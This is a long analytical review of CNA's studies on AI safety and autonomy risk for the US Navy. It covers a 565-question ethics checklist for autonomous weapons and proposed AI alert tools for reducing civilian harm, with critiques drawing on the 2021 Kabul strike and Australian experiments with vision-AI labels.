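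Lewis does not settle this, and his formal recommendations are milder than his argument. In them, he asks states to "consider and address" the risk that AI will make targeting more opaque, but he does not include the exclusion.

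## Two Navy studies of AI safety and autonomy risk, 2019 and 2021

CNA's next work on AI risk was for the people who buy and use the Navy's equipment. The Pentagon had told each military service to write an annex to the Defense Department's AI strategy, but the head of the Navy wanted a single plan for the Navy and the Marine Corps. Several of their offices formed a team that included CNA to write it. Lewis and Vavrichek (2019), in *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*, report that the team got little writing done, so CNA turned its outline into a complete first draft. CNA drew on its earlier studies, including *Redefining Human Control*, and argued for a section on policy, which some team members thought unnecessary.

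CNA published the draft in August 2019 without its usual review because the Navy needed it quickly. The job gave CNA a direct way to bring its research into Navy planning. It also made CNA a participant in the effort it advises on, and CNA wrote the draft in the Navy's voice ("We are not adopting AI for its own sake").

A month later Lewis finished *AI Safety*, his plan for managing the risks. He thought the Pentagon was focusing on ethics at the expense of safety. One board was writing ethical principles for AI, and the department's new AI center wanted to hire ethicists, but he saw no comparable steps to prevent civilian casualties, friendly fire and accidental escalation. Preventing them requires engineers and people who know military operations.

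Lewis gives several reasons why AI needs more attention than other new equipment. Nobody can fully follow how a machine-learning program reaches its answers, so the usual tests and approvals may not work. Allies may refuse to fight alongside weapons they consider unsafe. Most of the expertise is in industry. By his figures, five large technology companies spent six times as much on research as the US government in 2010 and 15 times as much in 2018. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts all of the companies' research but only federal spending on computing and networks.

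### Technical risks

Lewis separates technical risks, which come with any use of AI, from operational risks, which depend on the military task. The technical risks are bias, unpredictability and tampering.

His example of bias is American policing. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the Justice Department found pervasive discrimination against Black residents. A program that learns from such police records may repeat the discrimination even without data on race, because other facts in the records correlate with race. A military program could do the same when it helps decide whom to promote or detain.

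Fairness is hard to achieve partly because it has several meanings. Lewis takes four from Richard Berk of the University of Pennsylvania, and a made-up case shows how they conflict. Suppose a program looks for fighters among 1,000 men in each of two villages. In both, it flags 80 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 10 percent of the civilians.

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters among 1,000 men | 100 | 20 |
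| Fighters flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Civilians flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 47% | 14% |

Berk's "classification" fairness requires equal error rates, and the program meets this requirement because civilians in both villages have the same 10 percent risk of being wrongly flagged. The program fails badly on "forecasting" fairness, which requires flags to be equally reliable everywhere. It also fails on "outcome" fairness, because it flags 17 percent of the men in A and 11 percent in B. A stricter standard for village B would make flags there more reliable, but it would violate "treatment" fairness, which requires the same standard for every group.

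Lewis concludes that more of one kind of fairness necessarily means less of the others. This is too strong, since the conflict in the example disappears if both villages have the same share of fighters. But that share usually differs between real groups, so whoever orders such a program has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

Unpredictability can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the setting. When Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its engineers could not predict its moves. That did no harm in a board game, but a military aircraft that unexpectedly crossed a disputed border could start a war.

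Tampering includes taking over a machine, as Lewis says Iran did with an American RQ-170 drone in 2011. An enemy can also corrupt the data a machine learns from, or put a small patch on an object so that image-recognition software misidentifies it. Software that advises a ship's crew might then overlook a threat or recommend firing at an airliner.

Lewis wants the Navy to work on these risks with universities and companies, because it lacks the expertise to do the basic research itself. He describes this collaboration in some detail for bias, but for unpredictability and tampering he mostly refers the Navy to projects the Pentagon had already announced, which makes this the least detailed part of the plan.

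### Operational risks

The operational risks come from decision aids, which advise people, and from autonomous systems, which act without them. The main danger with decision aids is that people trust them too much or too little. Lewis describes an experiment at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in which 40 people followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" through an unfamiliar building. The robot went the wrong way, moved in circles or shut down. When the researchers then staged an emergency, everyone still followed it.

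The opposite failure is to ignore or misread good information. Lewis mentions the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which collided with a commercial ship although digital data on nearby shipping was available. The crew of USS Vincennes misread the altitude and identification signal of the Iranian airliner they shot down.

Lewis still expects people and machines to do better together than apart. He cites "centaur" chess, in which amateurs with ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and the best chess programs. The players experimented to learn how to combine their strengths with the computer's, and he wants the Navy to do the same. But the chess result depended on weaknesses in the programs of that time. As a program improves, it makes fewer mistakes for a person to catch, and the person's corrections become more likely to make things worse.

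Lewis's analysis of autonomous systems starts from the causes of friendly fire and civilian casualties that CNA had found in earlier studies. For example, information may not reach whoever is firing, or a means of identification can fail, as when troops display an orange panel that an infrared sensor cannot see. He adds the risk that an adversary will mistake an accidental collision or border crossing for a hostile act. Several of these causes would endanger people whether a human or a machine was firing, so they are a reasonable place to start, but they don't include mistakes that only software would make.

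### Nine ways to reduce the risk

The most practical part of *AI Safety* is a list of nine ways to make inadvertent engagements by autonomous weapons less likely. Lewis illustrates some of them with the defense of a naval port. Applied to a port with armed robot boats, the whole list might look like this:

1. **Shape the environment.** Keep civilian boats out of the waters nearest the port, so that defenders have more time to judge a boat that comes close.
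2. **Shape the concept of operations.** Station sensors farther out and warn approaching boats before firing.
3. **Change the system.** Fit the robot boats with loudspeakers and with a way to disable an intruder without killing anyone.
4. **Maintain situational awareness.** Track each boat from the moment it appears.
5. **Choose the right mode.** Require an operator's approval in normal traffic, and use automatic mode only under heavy attack. Warships with the Aegis air defense system already have both kinds of mode.
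6. **Supervise.** Have an operator follow where the robot boats are in relation to ferries and friendly patrols, and step in if something changes.
7. **Limit the effects.** Use small weapons, or allow attacks only on certain types of vessel.
8. **Accept risk to the machine.** Send a robot boat closer for a better look before deciding that a vessel is hostile.
9. **Plan for lost contact.** If jamming cuts the link to the operator, have the robot boats return to base.

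An unmanned system has a clear advantage over soldiers because its commander can accept risk to the machine. The troops at Kunar thought they were in danger, but a robot boat can wait if its commander is willing to lose it. Lewis's 2018 risk framework called for protections against lost communication but did not specify any. The plan for lost contact provides one, though an enemy could exploit it to clear the port's defenses by jamming them.

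Lewis argues that safety need not make a force less effective. He reports that when US special operations forces in Afghanistan re-examined their targeting, they harmed civilians less often and succeeded in more of their missions. Better information can plausibly have both effects. But a real attacker who is warned learns that the defenders have seen him, and a boat that has returned home can no longer protect anyone. The Navy would have to weigh the drawbacks of each measure separately, and the plan gives no method for doing so.

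### What Lewis asked of the Navy

Lewis makes six recommendations. The Navy should set up a board to question its assumptions about future war, run regular experiments with AI, and use the results to refine its ways of fighting. It should assess the experiments rigorously, work with industry and universities on the technical risks, and make someone responsible for managing risk.

Lewis supports the recommendations with cases of successful military innovation. The German army practiced tank tactics with ordinary vehicles before it had tanks, and the US Marine Corps formed a squadron to develop helicopter tactics before it had a helicopter. These cases show that a navy can start learning before the technology arrives. They are weaker evidence that boards and experiments cause success, because he does not examine failed innovations that had both. His plan also has no deadlines, budget or acceptable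 level of risk, so it would be hard to tell whether the Navy had carried it out.

That December, Lewis repeated his complaint for a wider audience in *AI Safety: Charting out the High Road*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. The article begins with China's use of AI in the mass detention of Uighurs. In the passage that CNA's staff profile quotes, Lewis accused the Pentagon of neglecting its promises to deal with the safety risks unique to AI and to use AI to make war safer. He noted that the Pentagon had made such commitments both in its own AI strategy and to other countries.

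In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This was progress mainly on ethics, which Lewis thought was already getting more attention than safety. The principles also gave engineers no way to test whether a machine met them.

### From 4,641 statements to 565 questions

Stumborg and colleagues tried to turn such principles into things an engineer can test. CNA (2022) called their study an "independent research effort", although it had two Navy sponsors, the Office of Naval Research and an office that helps set requirements for naval forces. A sponsor supplied a first list of risk categories from a group of Pentagon experts. The team chose to build its own from published documents, in four steps:

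1. They read almost 200 documents and wrote down every concern they found, 4,641 in all. The sources included campaigners for a ban, military doctrine, foreign governments' AI strategies, and work on self-driving cars and facial recognition.
2. They removed duplicates, along with concerns that autonomy does not cause, that are not legal or ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on.
3. They sorted what remained, phrased as questions, into groups of similar concerns. This left 565 questions in 13 groups, about 12 percent of the original number.
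4. They asked Defense Department experts who build, review or test autonomous systems to comment, and revised the list.

The standard government form at the front of the study puts the number of questions at 559, but the appendix contains 565. The form probably dates from an earlier draft.

The study's main strength is its breadth. The team included facial recognition because software that picks a face out of a crowd works much like software that picks a target. It also deliberately read many documents on China and Russia, whose governments want to lead in AI and have different ideas about civil rights.

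But the second step excludes some of the campaigners' main objections. No test can establish whether it is wrong for a machine to take a life, so that concern had to be dropped no matter how many documents raised it. The team applied the rule inconsistently, since it kept the question of whether a system might affect the "dictates of public conscience".

| Group | Questions | What they are meant to ensure |
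|---|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | 12 | Everyone uses terms such as "autonomous" in the same way |
| Continuity of legal accountability | 36 | Some person is legally accountable at every moment |
| Degree of autonomy | 15 | Commanders can raise or lower the system's autonomy |
| Necessity of autonomy | 43 | The advantage justifies the added risk |
| Command and control | 54 | People keep control, and the system fails safely if they lose it |
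| Protected persons and objects | 98 | The system can identify people and places it must not attack |
| Pre-operational audit logs | 53 | Records exist of the data, software and parts in the system |
| Operational audit logs | 49 | Records exist of what the system sensed and did |
| Human-machine teaming | 42 | People's judgment makes up for the machine's weaknesses |
| Test and evaluation | 34 | Tests resemble the conditions of real use |
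| Training and education | 32 | Everyone involved understands the system's limits |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | 19 | Conditions do not change too much during a mission |
| Civil and natural rights | 78 | Software does not treat people unfairly |

The authors take no side between "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control", since nobody can measure what is appropriate or meaningful. They argue that neither is enough because they ended up with 13 groups of concerns, not two. But the number of groups only shows that people have written about many concerns. Audit logs, testing and training are also ways for people to control a weapon, at least in the broad sense of "control" that Lewis used in 2018.

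### A contract requirement and a commander's check

These four questions, in shortened form, give an idea of the list:

- Can the system recognize symbols such as the Red Cross or Red Crescent?
- Can it tell its operator about a malfunction?
- Does the operator's choice of targets expire during the mission, so that the operator has to verify new ones?
- Does human control amount to "mindlessly" pressing a fire button when the software says so?

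The question about expiring targets concerns situations that change after the commander has approved an attack, a problem Ekelhof illustrated with a hospital.

A contracting officer can turn a question into a requirement by rewording it. In the study, the first question becomes a statement that the system shall recognize symbols such as the Red Cross. A manufacturer would still need to know how often the system must recognize them, from how far away and in what weather. A usable requirement might be recognition in 99 percent of attempts at 500 meters in daylight. Testers would need 299 attempts without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system met that standard.

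A commander can use the same list as a checklist before a mission, much as a pilot uses one before takeoff. For the question about malfunctions, for example, the commander considers whether enemy jamming, bad weather or a tired operator could interrupt contact with the system. If nothing could, the answer is yes and there is no risk to deal with. Otherwise the commander has to reduce the risk, accept it or leave the system behind.

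The authors expect a military lawyer on the commander's staff to choose the questions that fit the mission. They want the Pentagon to write such checklists into its guidance on legal support to operations.

### A mandatory requirement and a shared list

Stumborg and colleagues doubted that principles would change much without enforcement. They proposed using a "key performance parameter", the Pentagon's term for a feature so important that a new system is not worth having without it. It must be measurable and testable. Once it is in a contract, a company that fails to deliver it generally does not get paid.

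Four such parameters were already mandatory for everything the Pentagon bought. The study proposed a fifth for autonomous systems, the "presence of ethical use enablers". The name reflects the study's view that a machine cannot be ethical but can have features that help people use it ethically.

The official in charge of a program would drop any of the 565 questions that did not apply and divide the rest into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" requirements, which are desirable. If the program could not afford a threshold requirement, the official would have to find more money, relax the requirement or stop the program. Any remaining risk would pass to the commanders who received the system.

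The authors also proposed that the Pentagon keep a shared, official list of risks, starting with their questions and updated every quarter. It would be modeled on an existing menu of military tasks from which planners select what each mission needs. Most of the list would be public, so that companies, universities and critics could suggest changes. Publishing it would meet one of the main objections to CNA's casualty research, since outsiders could at least see what the military was checking for.

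### Problems with the checklist

CNA lists the questions in no order of importance, for two reasons. Importance depends on the mission, and counting how often a concern appears in the documents would be misleading. Only two of the documents mentioned recognizing surrender, for instance, although it is vital in many situations. Both reasons are sound, but they don't rule out a short list of requirements that every weapon must meet. Without such a list, officials under pressure to save time and money can decide, subject to review by oversight boards, that the hard questions are desirable rather than required. The new mandatory parameter might then require very little.

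Most of the questions call for a yes or a no, even where the answer is a matter of degree. One is whether a system can tell fighters from civilians. Of every 1,000 civilians, one system might mistake 50 for fighters and another only one, yet both could get a yes. The authors accept that a few of their terms are subjective, but this problem also affects clearly worded questions.

The paper suggests that the Pentagon could call a system "traceable" if an engineer can answer yes to all 53 questions about pre-operational records. But for seven of the questions the right answer is no, because they concern things that nobody should want, such as software of doubtful origin or waivers that let a program skip safety rules. A system with 53 yeses would have all of these faults. Rewording the questions would solve the problem, which an engineer would probably have noticed on first trying to fill in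 the list.

The list also fits some of CNA's own casualty cases poorly. The victims at Kunar were children, and at Uruzgan the report of children never reached the people who attacked, yet none of the 98 questions about protected persons and objects is about recognizing a child. In the Patriot shootdown, an officer misunderstood what an order would do in automatic mode. The appendix has a question about this kind of confusion and another about people who reflexively accept a machine's decision, but it lists both under civil and natural rights, a group it describes as being for systems other than lethal autonomous weapons. A weapons engineer who skipped that group would miss both questions.

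The study makes a similar mistake about human approval. It says that if a person has to approve a machine's decision before it takes effect, the person has made the decision and the machine is only an aid. That may be right legally, but it overlooks the danger that people will trust the machine too much, as Patriot crews did, even though the study itself raises this danger in its question about "mindlessly" pressing a button.

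Some of the experts who reviewed the list objected to questions that contradicted their organizations' positions. The team kept those questions because it wanted to record everyone's concerns and had no authority to settle the disputes. This prevented reviewers from quietly getting questions removed, but the appendix does not mark which questions were disputed. All the reviewers worked on the military side. Campaigners' writings helped shape the list, but no campaigner had a chance to say whether the team had understood them.

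Nobody had yet submitted an autonomous weapon for the Pentagon's senior review, so CNA could not test the list on a weapon going through it. CNA could have tested the list on something else, such as an existing air defense system, by having two teams fill it in separately. Differences between their answers would have shown which questions were too vague.

### CNA's naval autonomy work since 2021

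In March 2022 Jason Stack, an official at the Office of Naval Research, discussed the questions with Stumborg in *A Checklist for Ethical Autonomy*, an episode of CNA's podcast. CNA presented the study as a complement to the Navy's strategy for autonomous systems, a more modest role than the mandatory one the study had proposed.

CNA now coordinates its work on naval robots and autonomous systems through a program for the Navy, the Marine Corps and the other services. CNA's *Future Fleet Research Program* describes two main lines of work. One is the "hedge force" of small, increasingly autonomous systems that could find targets and keep an enemy from using the sea. The other is the design of a future fleet that combines cheap, expendable craft and larger uncrewed vessels with conventional warships. CNA's analysts evaluate the technology, help with experiments, and study how adversaries use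 similar systems.

The program's public titles from 2025 and 2026 include work on Ukraine's "Spiderweb" drone strikes and on how technology has shaped four years of war there. Undated titles cover Chinese ideas for drone swarms, autonomous systems for port security, and the risk that the Navy will outsource control of its drones. CNA's description of the program emphasizes rapid testing, lethality and affordability, and does not mention civilians.

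The program still lists the 2021 study and the podcast about it. Most of the program's products are classified or available only within the Defense Department, so a Navy office could be using the 565 questions without outsiders knowing.

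## Using AI to protect civilians (Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm, 2022)

In earlier CNA papers, Lewis and his colleagues mostly studied how to keep AI from harming civilians. In February 2022, he and Andrew Ilachinski, another CNA researcher, proposed using AI to protect them. Their software tools would detect signs that an attack was about to hit civilians and warn the people carrying it out. The tools would not fire weapons, and the people warned would still decide what to do.

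Lewis and Ilachinski base the case for using AI to protect civilians on the legal duty to take feasible precautions, which they call an "affirmative responsibility", and on the principle of humanity, which forbids suffering and destruction that a war's legitimate purpose does not require. In an October 2021 summary of their work, they wrote that minimizing the additional harm from AI "is not ambitious enough". Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a stronger legal argument, that a military's duty of "constant care" toward civilians includes trying to use AI to give attack planners better information.

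The duty covers only feasible precautions, so the legal argument is weak until a tool works. An army would have trouble justifying a decision to switch off a reliable warning system to save time, but an army that had never bought one could argue that it had no such system to use.

### How civilians come to harm

AI works best on narrow, well-defined problems, so Lewis and Ilachinski first had to define what goes wrong. They reviewed CNA's earlier studies of US and coalition operations in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Somalia, and of the Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen. They put the number of incidents at "several thousand" in one place and "about 2,000" in another. Their causes form a tree with two main branches:

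- **Misidentification:** the attackers aim at civilians, believing them to be a military target.
  - *Misperception:* the civilians' appearance, their behavior or some other information makes them seem to be a threat.
  - *Misassociation:* the attackers have correct information about a real target but attach it to the wrong people.
- **Collateral damage:** the attackers aim at a real target and also harm civilians nearby.
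  - *Expected harm:* they foresaw the harm and judged it proportionate.
  - *Unanticipated presence:* planners missed the civilians in their damage estimate, the civilians arrived after the estimate, the attackers overlooked them in a hurried attack, or they entered the area around the moment of firing. CNA calls this last group "transient" civilians.
  - *Unanticipated effects:* the weapon misses, damages more than the intended area, or sets off a further explosion.

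The tree covers only accidental harm that an attack causes directly. It leaves out deliberate attacks on civilians, and people who fall ill later because a strike cut off their water.

In most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm civilians. The proposed warnings could help in such cases by giving attackers information they lack, but could not prevent harm that a commander has foreseen and accepted.

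In its 2023 summary, CNA writes that every incident followed at least one of 12 "pathways to harm", and that AI could help at least partly with all of them. These pathways are probably the end points of the same tree, which also number 12: three sources of misperception, one kind of misassociation, one of expected harm, four of unanticipated presence and three of unanticipated effects.

Writers on the law of war describe similar causes. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* lists expected harm, misidentification, unnoticed civilians and unanticipated effects such as secondary explosions. CNA has not published how many incidents belong to each end of the tree. Misidentification was the cause about half the time in Afghanistan, and transient civilians were among the leading causes of harm in recent US operations, but this is not enough to tell which tool would save the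 most lives.

Most incidents also have more than one cause. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) compares the safeguards in an attack to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Lewis and colleagues found four kinds of hole: poor communication, poor knowledge of the civilians in an area, assumptions without evidence, and failure to consider safer options.

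On this account, a tool that fills just one hole could prevent an accident, but its warning has to reach someone who can stop the attack. At Uruzgan in 2010, an automatic alert that children were present would have given the analysts no new information, but it might have saved the passengers if it had appeared on the helicopter pilots' screens.

### The civilian protection life cycle

Lewis and Ilachinski place the tools in what they call the civilian protection life cycle, which covers what happens both before and after an attack. The cycle extends Lewis's 2018 argument that control involves much more than the decision to fire.

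| Stage | Example of what a military can do |
|---|---|
| Mission and mandate | Write rules of engagement that reduce the risk to civilians |
| Planning | Learn the civilians' pattern of life and rehearse the mission |
| Operational execution | Take time to check the target and look for people entering the area |
| Assessment | Use military and outside information to find out whom the attack harmed |
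| Response | Provide medical care, apologize and compensate victims |
| Learning and adapting | Look for patterns across many incidents |
| Institutional capacity | Change doctrine, training and equipment |

Two learning loops connect the stages. In the operational loop, a force uses its assessments to change what it does in the same war, as ISAF did when it kept revising its guidance in Afghanistan. In the institutional loop, the military changes its doctrine, training and equipment so the next force does not have to relearn the same lesson. This loop failed when the lessons from checkpoints in Iraq did not reach troops in Afghanistan.

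Artillery shows why a military needs the institutional loop. To protect friendly troops, gunners fire their first rounds beyond the target and then adjust back toward it. This is sensible on an empty battlefield, but in a city the first rounds may land on people who live behind the target. If no friendly troops are close, Lewis and Ilachinski would have gunners look for signs of civilians and place the first rounds on the side of the target away from them. A commander could order this for one battle, but gunners will keep doing what they learned in training until the doctrine changes.

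### Nine measures and 33 kinds of AI

Lewis and Ilachinski next made a table that matches 26 actions from the life cycle with 33 kinds of AI, such as object recognition, language analysis and simulated wargames. They marked the pairs where they thought the AI could help, about 190 of 858, or 22 percent. Learning the civilians' pattern of life got the most marks, with 19 of the 33 kinds. They write that so many plausible links "strongly" suggest there are many ways to use AI to protect civilians, most of them still unused.

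The table is poor evidence for that. Lewis and Ilachinski filled it in themselves, and a mark means only that they found a use plausible. They admit that readers may question individual marks, and their totals disagree. One table has 35 marks for the execution stage, but they count 43 in the commentary. They also write that AI is badly suited to open-ended work such as finding tactical alternatives, yet they say 11 kinds of AI could help with it.

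A second table is more useful because it starts from the causes of harm. It links four leading causes to nine protective measures, and those measures to kinds of AI. For the five broad measures, software could help planners learn civilians' pattern of life, estimate collateral damage, understand what else depends on a target, choose a weapon that suits the surroundings, and recognize when to wait.

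Lewis and Ilachinski use an example from ecology to explain how software might analyze what depends on a target. Researchers have adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the species whose loss would cause the most other extinctions. Similar methods might show planners that an electrical substation also powers the pumps that supply a hospital with water. Planners would need a good map of the city's networks, which they often lack.

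### Four alert tools

The other four measures are specific enough to build, and Lewis and Ilachinski recommend that governments start with them.

**People entering the target area.** Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack, so they can miss someone approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. The proposed tool would analyze video of the area around the target, much as Project Maven's software does to find targets, and alert the crew when a new person or vehicle appeared. The crew could then wait, call off the attack or, if the weapon was already in the air, try to steer it somewhere safer.

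The tool needs imagery of a larger area than the weapon will damage. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a person walking at 1.5 meters per second can cover 30 meters before it hits, and a car at 15 meters per second can cover 300. If the only camera has zoomed in on the target, the software cannot detect them approaching any better than the crew can. The software will also miss people indoors.

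Planners may estimate the danger to civilians days or weeks before an attack, and they have no standard way to check whether anything has changed since. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* describes an AI tool that would compare the images used for the estimate with recent ones and point out differences, such as more cars beside a building. The operator could then ask for a new estimate or postpone the attack.

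Many changes between images are irrelevant, such as shadows that have moved or cars parked in different places. It is more dangerous when the tool misses civilians. If a family was already hiding in the building when planners made the estimate, and is still there, the images may look the same and the tool will give no warning. Lewis and Ilachinski mention confirmed cases of families hiding in areas of heavy fighting where forces thought no civilians were left. They add that militaries do not correct their estimating models with the results of actual strikes, so even an up-to-date estimate may be wrong.

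Suppose a crew following a fighter's car loses sight of it under a bridge, then starts following a family's car on the other side. The AI tool would compare the car on the screen with earlier video and other intelligence, and warn the crew if it no longer matched. The crew would have to identify the target again before attacking.

Two cars of the same model and color could fool the software. It also would not help if the crew chose the wrong car from the start. It would correctly report that the car had not changed, and the crew might become more confident in its mistake. Swaps can also happen when one crew hands a target over to another and the second crew looks in the wrong place. To catch these swaps, the software would have to compare locations as well as pictures.

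**Protected symbols.** Hospitals and aid organizations mark buildings and vehicles with symbols such as the red cross or red crescent. Crews focused on a threat can overlook them, and infrared cameras make colors hard to tell apart. The tool would search the images for these symbols and alert the operator or a superior. That person would still have to check whether the marked building or vehicle is protected, since a hospital can lose its protection and fighters sometimes display the symbol illegally.

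Weather or fighting may damage a symbol so badly that neither a person nor a program can read it. Software that receives only infrared images has the same trouble with colors as the crew. A list of locations avoids these problems. In 2023 CNA described a system, then in development under the US aid agency USAID, through which hospitals and aid groups could report their locations directly to military networks. CNA cited the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a sign that existing arrangements for sharing this information needed to improve.

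With any of these alerts, the attack goes ahead unless somebody reacts. Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest an automatic pause, which would hold the attack until somebody decided to continue. The pause would protect civilians better when a crew is tired or distracted. But it could endanger troops who need help within seconds, and an enemy who knew about it could exploit it by painting a red cross on a truck full of weapons.

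### False alarms

The tools' usefulness depends heavily on their error rates, which Lewis and Ilachinski do not give. Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes and civilians enter the target area in 20 of them. A detector that notices 90 percent of these cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other strikes would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

| | Civilians enter | No civilians enter |
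|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 |

The crews get 116 alerts, and 98 of them (84 percent) are false. If they look again each time, they have 18 chances to avoid harming someone, but also 98 unnecessary delays. The delays may be well worth it when the target is a building. A false alarm here also does much less harm than one from a program that picks out suspected fighters, where the mistake can kill an innocent person.

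Crews may start ignoring the alerts. If they ignore half of them, they act on only nine of the 18 true ones. If engineers make the detector stricter, so that it catches only 70 percent of the cases but gives false alarms in just 1 percent of the other strikes, it produces 14 true alerts and about 10 false ones. If crews trust it enough to act on 90 percent of its alerts, they respond to 12 or 13 of the true ones, so the less sensitive detector protects more people.

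Using all four tools together makes this harder. If each gives a false alarm in 10 percent of strikes, independently of the others, crews will get at least one false alarm in about 34 percent of strikes. A military would therefore have to test the tools together, with real crews, to know whether they help.

### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

During the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone struck a car, killing the aid worker driving it, two other adults and seven children. The US military wrongly announced that the driver was a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, who was about to attack the airport.

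Lewis and Ilachinski use their tree to identify two causes of the civilian harm. The military misidentified the driver because of the car's appearance and behavior, and it did not expect the family in the courtyard. They suggest that an alert about people entering the area could have given commanders a reason to look again, and that an automatic pause could have given them time to do so. Software that tracked the civilians' pattern of life might also have cast doubt on the target, because the car had stopped at the office of an aid organization registered with USAID. US analysts had a process for checking whether a suspect visited places linked to the enemy, but no similar process for visits that suggested innocence.

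Lewis and colleagues add in their 2024 study that the driver had worked at the aid organization's building for several hours that day. The driver had also visited a police station under Taliban control, which would have been odd for a member of ISIS-K, since the Taliban and ISIS-K are enemies.

An alert about the family would not have corrected the main mistake, which was the belief that the car held a bomb meant for a crowded airport. Commanders who still believed this might have decided that the danger at the airport outweighed the harm to the people in the courtyard, or they might have waited and killed the driver somewhere else. Only the pattern-of-life software addresses the driver's identity, and it is not among the four tools that Lewis and Ilachinski recommend starting with. They write in their executive summary that several of the four could have helped, but when they discuss the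 strike, they name only the alert for people entering the area.

The detector might also have missed the family. According to Marguiles, the Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. If people could not make out children in the video, software might not have either.

The pattern-of-life software also looks more useful in hindsight. Lewis and Ilachinski knew that the driver was innocent when they picked out the stop at the aid office. On the day, analysts would have had to weigh that stop against everything that seemed suspicious. A bomber could also visit or work at an aid office, and ISIS-K could exploit the software if such visits automatically cleared a suspect. The software would also have needed data identifying the building as an aid office.

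Lewis and Ilachinski call the Kabul case a "validating step" for their findings. But they wrote while the military was still investigating, and their nine measures are so broad that some would fit almost any mistaken strike. A better test would be to run the software on recordings of many past strikes, including strikes on real fighters, without telling the testers which were which, and then count the useful and false warnings. CNA would be well placed to do this because it has access to military records.

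### Symbol recognition and shooting tests in Australia

Lewis and Ilachinski offer field evidence only in a footnote, where they write that Australian forces had conducted experiments "showing the utility" of recognizing protected symbols. They give no results from those experiments.

One Australian system with this function is Athena AI, made by a company of the same name. It looks for protected symbols, signs of surrender or injury, and people who are not fighting, and flags them to the operator as protected from attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system was developed. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios that required hard decisions based on little intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers then worked out how software could support the law of war in such cases, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework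 that the team reviews every six months. The operator can see the software's confidence level and how likely a blast is to cause damage nearby.

The process was careful, but Roberson and colleagues report no figures on how often the system recognizes a red cross or a surrendering soldier. They wrote four months after CNA's paper came out, when much of the testing was still to come. They are also describing their own project, and one of them works for the company.

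Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra have since examined whether such software changes what people do. One of them, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, told the Australian news outlet Region (2023) about software that could detect the red cross and red crescent as well as weapons and vehicles. The group ran its main experiments in 2024, and *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

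The researchers showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops and pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. The cadets controlled a simulated gun with a mouse and had orders to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films had a correct label of the kind Athena AI produces, some had a wrong label and some had none. The researchers wrote the labels themselves to control the mistakes. In one round, 54 cadets saw clear films, and in another, 27 saw darker, blurred ones.

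The cadets made the correct decision 77.6 percent of the time with clear films and 69.4 percent with blurred ones. The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. The object the stranger held mattered much more, especially when it was an oddly shaped camera. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent if the object was a rifle and 32 percent if it was the camera. In the blurred films these figures fell to 87 and 20 percent. The correct decision with the camera was to hold fire, so most cadets would have shot someone who was only holding a camera. CNA found this kind of misperception in Afghanistan.

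The experiment was too small to show that labels never matter. In one blurred case, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, and even this gap was not statistically significant. The films were also easier to judge than real combat, with one clearly visible stranger and plenty of time. When the films were blurred, more cadets said the labels had influenced them.

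These labels described an object that the cadets were already looking at, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that the cadets mostly trusted their own eyes. A CNA alert about someone outside the crew's view could be more useful, because it would tell the crew something new. The experiment did not test how people respond to such an alert or to a protected symbol.

Many cadets also reported that once they had seen a wrong label, they stopped trusting later ones, even when they were correct. This finding applies directly to CNA's tools because in the example with 1,000 strikes, 84 percent of the alerts are false, so a crew's first alert will probably be false. Training could prepare crews for this by showing them how often the software is wrong and why they should still look.

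### Whether militaries will want the tools

Lewis and Ilachinski doubt that militaries will pursue their ideas. They write that what remains is "a matter of will", and they had not seen any military looking for equipment because it would protect civilians. Militaries bought precision weapons to hit their targets more effectively, though officers often mention them as an example of such equipment.

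CNA has since tried to persuade militaries that protecting civilians is in their own interest. In its 2023 summary, it argues that civilian harm disrupts operations, creates grievances that can prolong a war, and has become harder to hide. In 2024 Lewis and colleagues described officers' fear that the military will have to fight "with one hand tied behind its back". They replied that protecting civilians is not the same as restraint and can help attacks hit the right target.

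This argument is strongest for misidentification. A crew that bombs a family's car by mistake has also let the fighter it was after escape, so an alert that the crew has switched to the wrong car helps both the military and the family. It is weaker when civilians are close to a real target, because waiting for them to leave may give the target time to leave too. Alerts for protected symbols probably offer the least military advantage, although Lewis and Ilachinski consider them the most straightforward of the tools to build.

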